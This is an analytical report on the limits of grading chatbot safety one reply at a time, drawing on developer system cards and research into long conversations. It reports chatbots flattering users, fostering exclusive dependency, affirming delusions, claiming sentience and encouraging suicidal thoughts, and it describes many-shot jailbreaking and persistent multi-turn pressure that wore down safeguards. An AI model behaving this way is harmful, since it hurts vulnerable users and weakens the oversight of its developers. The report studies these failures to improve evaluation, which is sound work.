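# Single-reply ratings and the cumulative effects of months of chatbot conversation

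## How chatbot replies are graded one at a time

A chatbot is a program that converses with a person in text or speech. Two of the best known, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which developers train on enormous amounts of text until they can reply fluently to almost anything. People use chatbots for homework, code and letters, and some also use them for company, to talk over a bad day or say good night. Developers test each new model before release, on intimate conversations as well as dangerous ones, and usually publish the results in a document called a system card. Most of those tests grade one reply at a time. But one harm that researchers fear from chatbot companionship develops over months, as a person sees less and less of other people because the chatbot fills the time. It is far from clear that grading single replies can detect this.

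In this report, a *turn* is one message from the user or the chatbot, and a *reply* is a chatbot's turn. A *conversation* is a single thread of turns. Each time the user sends a message, the software gives the model the thread so far, and the model uses it to write its reply. A *session* is one uninterrupted period of use, so someone who opens the same thread on Monday and again on Thursday has had two sessions but one conversation. A *user history* is all of one person's conversations with a chatbot over weeks or months.

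### The procedure

A reply-level test runs roughly like this:

1. The developer writes a policy, which describes what good and unacceptable replies look like on a given topic.
2. Staff choose test prompts, meaning messages that a user might send. They can invent them, generate them with a language model or take them from real use.
3. They give the model each prompt, either with nothing before it or at the end of a fixed earlier conversation.
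4. They collect one reply and stop.
5. A grader, who may be a person or may be another language model, compares the reply with the policy and marks it.
6. The developer reports the share of replies that pass.

Let $h$ be everything the model receives, $r$ its reply, and $g(h, r)$ the grade, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Over $N$ test cases, the pass rate is $\frac{1}{N}\sum g(h_i, r_i)$, where each term is the grade of exactly one reply.

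Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) published every step of *INTIMA*, their test of how models answer people who treat them as companions. They searched a ChatGPT forum on Reddit for posts containing the word "companion", picked 53 detailed personal accounts, and sorted what users described into behaviours such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people. Three language models then wrote 368 prompts covering 31 of these behaviours. In one, a grateful user tells the chatbot "you're the only one who truly understands me". The researchers sent each prompt to four models with no earlier conversation and kept one reply from each. Another model, Qwen-3, used the prompt, the reply and the category definitions to rate each category as low, medium or high. In all four models, traits that encourage attachment outweighed traits that set limits on it.

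### OpenAI's emotional-reliance test

Emotional reliance means turning to a chatbot for emotional support, which is not harmful in itself. *Overreliance* is emotional reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. OpenAI's test is named for emotional reliance, but its policy targets overreliance, in the form of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

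OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how staff first wrote a "taxonomy", the company's term for a detailed guide to sensitive conversations and the replies it does and doesn't want in them. Outside experts reviewed the definitions. Staff then assembled more than 1,000 hard conversations, and a language model graded the replies. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model failed about 49 in every hundred cases (a score of 0.507), and the 3 October update failed between two and three (0.976).

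Some of that very large improvement comes from how OpenAI built the test. The company chose cases that its existing models were handling badly, so a low first score was close to guaranteed, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The metric, "not_unsafe", also requires only that a reply contain nothing the policy forbids. OpenAI's public post gives the same results (as 50% and 97%) under the description "compliant with our desired behavior", which sounds like a higher bar.

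OpenAI reports that clinicians separately reviewed 507 replies to conversations that showed signs of emotional reliance, and found 42% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older one. The 507 evidently counts replies rather than clinicians, since the company's three samples add up to 1,814 and it describes a review of "more than 1,800" replies. The automated test used a different baseline, so the two results don't contradict each other. But the automated grader found that the new model almost never failed, while the clinicians found that it still gave 58 undesired answers for every hundred from GPT-4o.

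Across the sensitive topics OpenAI tested, the clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement is chance, since two people answering a yes-or-no question by coin flip would agree half the time. An automated grader that applies one written policy will be more consistent than a panel of psychiatrists, but not necessarily more accurate. The 0.976 score is best read as a measure of how well replies conform to OpenAI's policy as one grader interprets it.

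The same reply can get different ratings under different policies. In OpenAI's example of a good reply, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people, and the model answers that it is there to "add to the good things people give you, not replace them". The model also says it can be there "anytime" and ends with a question that invites another message. Kaffee and colleagues count offers of constant availability and follow-up questions among the traits that reinforce companionship, so their grader would probably have marked this reply as both reinforcing companionship and discouraging it.

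Scores also change when the test changes. Sixteen days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported a score of 0.688 on emotional reliance for the August model, instead of 0.507, and 0.986 for the October model. The newly released GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.945. The October model still scored higher than the August model, but the August model's reported failure rate had dropped by more than a third. OpenAI had said that the new tests might evolve. These scores are useful for comparing models within one table, but not for much beyond that.

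### Blind grades and grades with a history

Some single-reply tests, including INTIMA, show the model one message and nothing else, which is what critics of such testing often have in mind. Anthropic runs one for suicide and self-harm, in which Claude gets a single message "without any prior conversation or context". When the message showed clear risk, the three Claude 4.5 models replied appropriately between 98.6% and 99.3% of the time. Anthropic left out the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation on its website, to see the model's underlying tendencies.

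OpenAI's emotional-reliance test gives the model a conversation and grades the next reply it writes. OpenAI describes the conversations in these tests as typically very long and "seeded" with bad replies from past models, so the model inherits a thread that has already gone wrong and passes if it doesn't carry on in the same way. This is much harder than answering a lone message, and it partly addresses the usual complaint that grading single replies ignores the conversation before them. A reply that would be fine as an opening can be plainly wrong after fifty turns of escalating dependence, and a grader who can see the thread can mark it accordingly.

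In both designs, the user never responds to the model's reply. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) call this static evaluation in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of research on longer exchanges. The history is fixed in advance, and the model's reply has no effect on any later turn. In an interactive test, the user's next message depends on the conversation so far and the model's latest reply. Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*. They count a scripted dialogue whose later prompts are already written as sequential but not interactive, however many turns it has.

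Suppose one model's reply would lead a user to phone their sister, while another's would keep the same user chatting until two in the morning. Both replies pass if neither breaks the policy, because the test ends before their different effects appear.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) contrasts grading "a single response within a fixed dialogue" with newer tests in which a language model plays the user and reacts to each reply. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) listed emotional reliance only among the newer tests, although the published figure is still the share of individual messages that pass. Fixed conversations remain the main safety benchmark in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September. The same month, Anthropic reported single-turn and multi-turn results separately for Claude Mythos 5.1. The model answered harmful single messages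 badly somewhat more often than recent Claude models had, but did about as well as its predecessor over several turns.

### Why developers keep using it

Xuan and colleagues want evaluators to go beyond grading single replies, but they acknowledge that the method solves real problems. Fixed prompts let evaluators compare many models at scale, and anyone can repeat the test. Interactive tests cost more, and Xuan and colleagues don't want every evaluation to become an expensive simulation. Automated graders keep costs down and are reasonably reliable on general tasks. Li and colleagues cite an early study in which strong language models agreed with human evaluators over 80% of the time.

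Fixed tests also make it clear what caused a difference in scores. When two models answer the same message after the same history, their replies differ only because of the models and random variation in word choice, most of which averages out over a large set of cases. In live conversations, users respond to what each model said, so after the first reply some of the difference comes from the user.

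Grades for single replies are also easy to use in training. Developers shape a model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning, in which replies that score well make similar replies more likely in future. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring replies for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and using the score as a reward signal. A harm that appears after four months is harder to train against, because somebody would first have to work out which of several hundred replies to penalise. But OpenAI uses its taxonomies both to teach the model and to measure it, so a high score is partly evidence that the model has learned the taxonomies, and only weak evidence about whatever they leave out.

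*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the major laboratories for presenting results on static tests as signs of safety progress, although such tests miss harms that emerge over long conversations. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) points to documented cases, one of which ran to more than 5,000 messages, and argues that grading isolated replies cannot show how their effects accumulate. *CompanionBench* (2026) objects that static cases do not "fork", meaning that the conversation never branches according to what the tested chatbot writes. All three works introduce their own methods, which gives them a reason to stress these limits, but a test that stops after one reply still cannot observe what follows.

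Reply-level grades can still help against slow harms. A policy can mention patterns, as OpenAI's does, and when a user says they have given up on people, one reply is enough to judge how the model handles it. Such harms are harder to catch when the user never mentions them.

### Three problems that are easy to confuse

Complaints about single-reply grades tend to run together three problems that call for different tests. The examples below are invented.

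*Degradation* means that a model's replies get worse as the conversation grows. For example, a man asks early on whether he can stop taking his medication, and the chatbot tells him to speak to his doctor. Two hundred turns later, after hours of agreeable talk, he asks again, and the chatbot helps him plan a date to stop. Any competent grader who saw the later reply would fail it, so catching it only requires a test long enough to reach that point and the money to run it.

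*Accumulation* is harm that comes from many replies together, each of them acceptable. Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot every evening about a quarrel with her brother. Each reply is kind, accepts her account (the chatbot has no other) and suggests nothing rash. After four months she has read well over a hundred sympathetic versions of her own side and has stopped considering his. A grader reading the replies one at a time could pass them all, and a longer test wouldn't help unless someone also graded the replies together.

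The last problem is an *effect outside the transcript*, a change in the user's life that the chats may not show. The main example is *displacement*, in which time with a chatbot replaces time with people. Suppose a man who has moved to a new city spends an hour each night chatting with a chatbot about films and recipes. He used to spend that hour on the phone with an old friend, and the calls have stopped. He never mentions the friend, so someone could read his entire chat history and grade it perfectly without learning about the calls. INTIMA counted a reply as isolating only if it openly placed the AI above people. That was the rarest of the attachment-reinforcing traits, and nothing in this man's chats would come close to it.

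## What developers admitted in 2025

Between April and December 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published several statements about how their chatbots go wrong. These admissions deserve some weight because developers can see conversations that outsiders can't and have little reason to exaggerate their faults. Most of the admissions are narrow, though, and the wording matters.

### The Bing precedent

Microsoft had trouble with long conversations two years earlier. In February 2023 it opened a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, to a limited group of testers. After a week, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge*, a series of posts for those testers, that Bing could become repetitive or drift into an unintended tone in chats of 15 or more questions. It suggested this happened because a long thread could confuse the model about which question it was answering and because the model tended to copy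 the tone of the user's messages. Microsoft also reported in that post that 71% of testers had given Bing's answers a thumbs-up.

Days later, Microsoft limited testers to 50 exchanges per day and five per conversation, after which they had to clear the thread and start again. In a follow-up, Microsoft said that such long, intricate chats were "not something we would typically find with internal testing". Testers asked for longer chats, and Microsoft soon raised the limit to six exchanges per conversation, with more increases to come.

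The cap was a crude way to limit degradation, since little can go wrong in a thread of five exchanges. It did much less about accumulation, because after the thread was cleared the user still remembered the conversation, even though the model had no record of it, and could open a new thread immediately.

### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing it because the model had become too eager to please. The company wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily.

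OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Each of the update's changes, including this one, had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Besides flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

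Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests, which involve no live users, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new model while the company tracked their ratings and usage. Some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, and later said this was the wrong call. Its launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy and did not yet incorporate its research on emotional reliance.

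OpenAI's admission is weaker evidence against reply-level grades than it may seem. Replies that urge impulsive actions are bad in themselves, and a grader with a rubric for sycophancy could have failed many of them one at a time. OpenAI conceded that a user's approval in the moment is a poor guide to what is good for that user, and that training on it probably made the model worse. Its remedy has a similar weakness over a longer period, because someone who has swapped evenings with friends for evenings with ChatGPT may be satisfied with ChatGPT for years.

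In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025), OpenAI said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It also admitted that GPT-4o had, in rare cases, failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. OpenAI said that it doesn't measure success by time spent, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But it tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, and treats their return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. This measure counts someone who returns every night because they have nobody else to talk to the same as someone who returns every night for help with spreadsheets.

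The same day, OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. The idea was months old, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Researchers from OpenAI and MIT had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people for a month. They found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. OpenAI's safety researchers then suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, and the company acted on the suggestion only after reports of severe effects on some users. The researchers had posted their findings online in March, a month before the flattering update.

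### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI made its plainest admission about conversation length on 26 August 2025, in *Helping people when they need it most*. It said that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. As an example, it described a user who at first gets a proper referral to a crisis line after disclosing suicidal thoughts, but who much later in the same exchange gets a reply that the safeguards should have prevented.

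The example is a clear case of degradation, but OpenAI did not say how many messages it takes for safeguards to weaken, how often this happens or what causes it. OpenAI also worded the claim cautiously, saying that safeguards "can sometimes" be less reliable and that the model "might eventually" give the bad answer.

In the same passage, OpenAI acknowledged that it was still researching how to make the model behave well across conversations, so that someone who expressed suicidal intent in one chat and later opened another would still get an appropriate reply. Someone grading a single reply would miss this kind of failure even after reading the whole chat, because the warning sign is in an earlier one.

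OpenAI wrote the post after what it called "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026), an article on testing chatbots for mental-health safety, describes several such cases. In one, a 16-year-old in California died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversation with ChatGPT and over 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. The chatbot allegedly gave him practical help towards the end. Weakened safeguards might explain those last replies but not any effect the earlier months of conversation had on him, and OpenAI's post does not discuss such effects.

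### The 95% figure

Two months later, on 27 October, OpenAI reported progress on the problem. It had built a new set of long conversations, based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail on them. It estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in longer conversations.

Taken at face value, this is good news, and the failure rate in ordinary long chats on the same subject is probably even lower, because the test conversations were harder than normal ones. OpenAI also published a chart comparing its August and October models. According to Morrin, the test ran to 40 turns, and the August model's share of desirable replies fell as the conversation grew longer, while the October model's stayed more stable. The chart therefore supports the August admission with data, at least for the older model.

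But OpenAI did not define "reliability". It could mean that 95% of replies are acceptable. If failures were independent, a conversation with 20 replies would then have only a 36% chance of containing no bad reply, since $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, so the real chance is likely higher. "Reliability" could also mean that 95% of conversations contain no bad reply, in which case the model is much safer. Someone choosing a chatbot for a vulnerable relative would want to know which OpenAI meant.

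OpenAI also didn't say in its text how many conversations it used or how long they were. The figure is missing from the system card addendum it published the same day, which contains the rest of the test scores.

Comparing the figure for long conversations with OpenAI's other results can also mislead. The same October model scored lower, at 91%, on a separate set of more than 1,000 challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide. The gap is more likely due to differences between the two sets, or the two measures, than to the model being safer in long conversations.

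The test also covers a narrow subject. According to the chart's caption, the conversations involved users asking for instructions for self-harm or suicide. Handling these requests well is important, since OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be 750,000 people a week at the 500 million users it reported in April. Mishandling them is also among the easiest failures to recognise in a transcript. A model could refuse every such request over 40 turns and still encourage a lonely user to rely on it more each week.

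### Long tests and live use

In its GPT-5.1 system card addendum of 12 November, OpenAI disclosed that it typically seeds its long offline tests with bad replies from past models. A seeded test measures whether a model can recover from another model's mistakes. A model that does this well might still drift into such mistakes itself after a hundred turns, which the test doesn't measure.

OpenAI also compared these tests with live use, estimating during A/B tests how often the new models gave real users undesired replies in sensitive situations. For emotional reliance, the two methods gave conflicting results on GPT-5.1 Thinking, a version of the model that reasons before it answers. It scored slightly worse than its predecessor offline (0.785 against 0.812), but the live measurements showed an improvement with high statistical confidence. For GPT-5.1 Instant, both methods pointed to a slight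 decline from the October model, although the live evidence was weak.

Both results for GPT-5.1 Thinking could be right. OpenAI says the offline tests are closer to a worst case, and that live measurements can reflect changes in how users behave. Still, a small change in the score on long, seeded conversations did not predict even whether replies to real users would get better or worse, and the score is even further removed from effects on those users' lives. OpenAI released both models and said it was still investigating their performance on emotional reliance.

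### Anthropic's two scores

In December, Anthropic published the share of cases in which each Claude model responded appropriately to single messages about suicide and self-harm, next to the share for longer conversations on the same subject.

| Model | Single messages with clear risk | Multi-turn scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (older) | 97.2% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% |
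| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% |

The rows don't measure how much a model deteriorates during a conversation, because Anthropic's single-message and multi-turn tests differ in more than length. The single-message scores cover only clear-cut cases, such as a user in crisis asking for methods of self-harm, where a good reply is fairly easy to define. The multi-turn scenarios vary in severity and urgency. To pass, Claude has to do things like ask clarifying questions and offer resources without being overbearing, while neither refusing too much nor revealing too much. A model that behaved consistently from the first turn to the last could still score lower on the multi-turn test because it is harder.

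Anthropic also explains changes in behaviour over a conversation differently from OpenAI. It says that models' behaviour sometimes evolves "as the user shares more context", which need not involve any weakening of safety training. Morrin infers that the scenarios ran to 15 turns, and points out that Anthropic reported only one overall score for each model. Without a score for each turn, nobody outside the company can tell whether Claude's replies got worse towards the end.

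Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 were 1.4 percentage points apart on single messages but 30 points apart on the multi-turn scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 did as well as Opus 4.5 on single messages and 8 points worse on the scenarios. Someone who saw only the single-message results would have concluded that all three models were about equally good and missed that Opus 4.1, the oldest, handled nearly half of the multi-turn scenarios badly. This is probably the best evidence in any developer's 2025 statements that a high reply-level score can hide a serious weakness.

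Anthropic also ran a replay test, in which models continued real past conversations where an earlier Claude may have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 was worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at correcting course. Anthropic attributes this to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, found that this could feel excessive to users, and reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5.

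### Google, Meta and Character.AI

Google and Meta appear to have made no comparable admission about long conversations, although outsiders raised the issue with both. In November 2025 the nonprofit Common Sense Media and a Stanford laboratory tested ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta AI with accounts posing as teenagers in distress. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* concludes that "strong single-turn performance masks multi-turn failures". The chatbots usually replied appropriately to one explicit message about suicide, but much less well in longer exchanges. The testers recommended that companies fix the problem or limit the length of teenagers' conversations, much as Microsoft had done for all users. The comparison has the same flaw as Anthropic's, because testers often hinted at problems in the longer exchanges instead of naming them, and a chatbot may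 miss a hint in a conversation of any length.

Harrison Dupré's *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens* includes the companies' replies. Google said it has policies and safeguards for minors and that its experts keep working on new risks. Meta said the testing took place before it introduced important updates. Neither company addressed the length of conversations.

Meta's concessions that year concerned the topics its chatbots discussed with teenagers. In August a spokesperson admitted that the company's earlier guidelines for chats with teenagers had been inadequate (The Decoder, 2025), and Meta said its chatbots would stop discussing self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and romance with them. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), published in July 2026, describes a review in which more than 75 clinicians assessed replies to hundreds of prompts.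 One of the clinicians said the review also considered follow-up and the wider context of the conversation. Meta did not say whether its safeguards hold up over time.

Google has also said little about this. In *An update on our mental health work*, Google executives Jones Bell and Richardson (2026) announced that once Gemini detects a possible crisis, the option to contact a hotline will stay visible for the rest of the conversation. This would help with the failure in OpenAI's example, since the hotline would no longer depend on what the model writes two hundred messages later. They didn't present the change as a response to weakening safeguards. In *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, a response to a suit involving a Gemini user, Google conceded that AI models "are not perfect" and said that Gemini had referred the man to a crisis hotline "many times". Each referral may have been a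 correct reply, but counting correct replies can't show whether the whole exchange was safe.

Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters, came closest to acknowledging that chat can cause harm even when no reply is bad. On 29 October it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. According to the announcement, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company had received questions about how such chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Perfect controls would make every reply acceptable, so any remaining harm would have to come from something other than a bad reply.

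But Character.AI was passing on other people's questions and offered no findings of its own on them. It also faced several lawsuits, at least one connected to a teenager's suicide, and an inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Futurism noted that the announcement did not mention the lawsuits.

The measures limited use rather than the content of replies. Until the ban took effect on 25 November, the company restricted under-18s to two hours of chat a day at first, then less. Adults kept full access. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the plaintiffs, told Nolan that the company had left in place the design features that foster emotional dependency, for adults as well as children. Jain also worried about the psychological effect of cutting off young users who had already become dependent, a risk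 that bad replies alone would not explain.

### Slow change in the user

Most of the 2025 statements are about models mishandling acute danger, often late in a chat. This is partly because the statements were prompted by deaths and crises in the news, which made unsafe answers the urgent problem. Unsafe answers are also easier to find in a developer's logs than gradual changes in a person.

OpenAI's October post comes closer, estimating that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It warns that such conversations are hard to detect and measure. The estimate is a weekly snapshot, so it can't distinguish someone whose attachment has grown for six months from someone who had one bad week. It also depends on what people write, so it probably misses users who never mention their attachment.

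Morrin argues that people can deteriorate without any openly unsafe text, through compulsive use, lost sleep, withdrawal from human contact and a narrowing focus on the chatbot. Transcripts are a poor guide to this because two people can write similar messages in very different states of mind, and the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. Morrin therefore wants researchers to follow the person as well as the text, for example by asking how much someone wants to keep chatting and how they slept that night.

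In its month-long study with MIT, OpenAI had already measured people's social outcomes as well as their messages. In its later posts that year on sycophancy, distress and emotional reliance, OpenAI reported no new measurements of users' social lives.

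## Why safeguards weaken as a conversation grows

A developer fixes a language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, before release, and the software then runs the same model on the thread for each reply. If the two-hundredth reply is worse than the second, the cause must be the text that has built up in between or the software around the model. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, but it did not explain why. Researchers have proposed three main mechanisms. The model may continue a pattern from its own earlier replies, text from early in the thread may lose influence, or emotional talk may move the model away from the character its developer trained.

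### Earlier replies as precedent

Language models write by predicting what comes next, and they adapt to patterns in the text they are given. Researchers call this in-context learning. It lets someone paste in three invoices and get a fourth in the same format.

The same ability can work against safeguards. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, a study of how models answer users with delusional beliefs, point to an attack called many-shot jailbreaking. The attacker fills the prompt with examples of a model behaving badly, and the more examples there are, the more likely the model is to do the same. A thread with forty indulgent replies to a troubled user contains forty such examples, even though the user isn't attacking the model.

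*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found a similar decline in tasks unrelated to safety. When models carried out long series of steps, their accuracy per step fell as the steps added up. They made more mistakes when the thread already contained their own mistakes. Larger models were just as prone to this, though letting a model reason before answering reduced it.

The most direct safety test, *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, September 2026), used three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and two requests that a model should refuse. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pressing for the same thing, and a separate program, Llama Guard 4, marked every reply safe or unsafe. In short conversations, each side wrote two alternative messages at every point, and the researchers followed every resulting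 branch. They also ran 2,500 long conversations for each model and request. The longest reached depth 101, which counts both sides' messages, so the final one was the chatbot's 51st reply.

| Model | Request | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | first | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | second | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | first | 100% | 43% | 22% |
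| Llama-3.2-3B | second | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | first | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | second | 100% | 52% | 36% |

In every row, at least two thirds of the fall came within the first six replies, so even a fairly short test would have caught most of it.

The simulated user's messages generally became milder over the long conversations, but the chatbot's replies kept getting worse. If only the latest message mattered, the replies should have improved. Salmani and Lewis think earlier concessions may have made later ones more likely, but they caution that a mild message can still pursue the same aim, and that their design can't separate the effect of length from that of repetition or of the model's own earlier replies. The experiment is good evidence that safeguards can collapse under persistence. It provides little evidence of how often they do, because few lonely people behave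 like this simulated user and the models are much smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of precedent. They replayed 589 stretches of real conversation, each up to 20 messages long, from 18 people who reported psychological harm linked to chatbots. Models wrote a fresh reply to each user message, and another model graded it. When the researchers put 350 more messages from the original thread before a stretch, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm in users who expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

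Thread length still had an effect when it was estimated separately from how often the chatbot had already shown the behaviour in that thread. Each additional 100 messages raised the rate of relational behaviour, such as expressing romantic feelings for the user, by about 6 percentage points and the rate of delusional replies by about 4, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4. Length had no clear effect on flattery or on helping with harmful plans. The chatbot's earlier behaviour in a thread is therefore probably part of the explanation, but not all of it.

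### Early text losing influence

A model can use only the text that fits in its context window. According to Nicholls and colleagues, the original ChatGPT could hold about 3,000 words, so it soon lost access to the start of a conversation. Some current models can take in over a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). But a model that can read a whole conversation may not use all of it equally well. In *Context Rot*, the software company Chroma tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks.

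In the best-known experiment on conversations, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 tasks that a user would normally set in one message, including coding, arithmetic and summarising. They cut each task into pieces and had a second language model, playing the user, reveal at most one piece per turn. A word problem about making snowballs became five messages, the last of which mentioned that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes. They tested 15 models, ten times on each task, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

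Laban and colleagues found that models scored 39% lower on average when a task was spread over several turns than when they got it all in one message. When the researchers gave all the pieces at once as a bulleted list, the models kept about 95% of their single-message score, so the loss came from spreading out the information and hardly any of it from rewording. The scoring favoured the longer conversations, because the researchers gave a model credit for the best of its several attempts.

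A model's best runs got only slightly worse, but the gap between its best and worst runs on the same task more than doubled. In another example of the precedent problem, models tended to guess at details the user hadn't yet supplied, commit to a wrong answer too soon and then build on it.

These results give some support to the idea that text loses influence as a conversation grows. When the simulated user restated everything in a final message, GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59% to 77%, recovering about half of its loss. But the models gave too much weight to the first and last turns and too little to the middle ones. A developer's standing instructions come at the start, so they don't seem to be the text most at risk.

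The study is also weaker evidence about long conversations than its frequent citation suggests. It measured whether answers were correct, and accuracy dropped as soon as the researchers split a task over two messages. Splitting it into as many as eight made little further difference, so the drop is hard to attribute to the growing length of the conversation.

It is also unclear how far this mechanism applies to safeguards. Much of what makes a chatbot decline a dangerous request comes from its training, which does not change as the conversation grows. More likely, the accumulated text comes to outweigh that training, as in a many-shot attack.

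### Drifting from the trained character

A model that has only learned to predict text can continue the lines of any character, such as a judge or a pirate. Developers then train it to play a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues looked for this character inside three open-weight models.

As a model writes, each token produces a long list of internal numbers called activations. The researchers had each model play up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged its activations for each one. They then computed

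$$a = \bar{v}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{v}_{\text{roles}}$$

where $\bar{v}_{\text{assistant}}$ is the average activation when the model answers as itself and $\bar{v}_{\text{roles}}$ is the average over all the roles it fully played. The result, $a$, is a direction in the space of activations. Measuring how far the activations of a given reply lie along it shows how close the model is to its usual character at that point in the conversation.

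Coding and how-to questions kept the models near their usual position. Emotional disclosures from vulnerable users moved them away from it, as did pressing the models to reflect on their own nature. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it was encouraging the user's suicidal thoughts. When the researchers capped the models' activations to keep them within the normal range along this direction, harmful replies became less common and the models' general abilities didn't decline.

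This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the internal state changed the behaviour. But the evidence comes from three open-weight models, and outsiders can't inspect the activations of ChatGPT or Claude to see if the same thing happens there. Drift is also compatible with the other explanations. Activations depend on the text of the thread, so a run of indulgent replies may be what moves them.

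Drift explains why the subject of a conversation matters, which length alone can't. Someone who spends two hundred turns on a spreadsheet is probably at little risk of it, but a person who talks to a chatbot about loneliness and asks if it cares about them is having both kinds of conversation that made the models drift.

Logs of real use are consistent with this. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), researchers classified 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm. The chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages, and such messages were much more common in longer conversations, as were declarations of romantic interest. But the logs can't show whether longer conversations lead to these messages, because people may talk for longer with a chatbot that professes to love them.

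### Models that get safer with more history

Nicholls and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by giving every model the same history. A researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn user, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5. Lee came to believe that reality was a computer simulation, and the chatbot took on a name and claimed to be becoming conscious. The researchers then sent a set of test messages to five models with none of this history, the first 50 turns, or all of it. In one message, Lee proposed to stop taking psychiatric medication.

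Human coders scored each reply from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion as true, and on four protective ones, such as directing the user to outside help. GPT-4o's average risk score was 0.77 with no history, 1.50 with the partial history and 2.12 with the full history, while its protective score fell from 0.71 to 0.15. Gemini 3 Pro's risk score also rose. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.65 for risk with no history, the highest of the five models.

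The protective scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant instead rose as the history grew. These models responded to a long thread as a record of someone becoming unwell. They often drew on the established relationship when changing their approach, for example by taking responsibility for earlier mistakes so that the user wouldn't feel betrayed by the change. Nicholls and colleagues describe the difference as whether a model treats the dialogue as "a worldview to inherit or as evidence to evaluate".

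The experiment used only one invented user and, with few exceptions, one reply for each combination of model, message and history. The coders didn't know which model they were scoring, but they could tell how much history it had. Even so, the models differed greatly, which is hard to reconcile with the view that long conversations inevitably erode safeguards.

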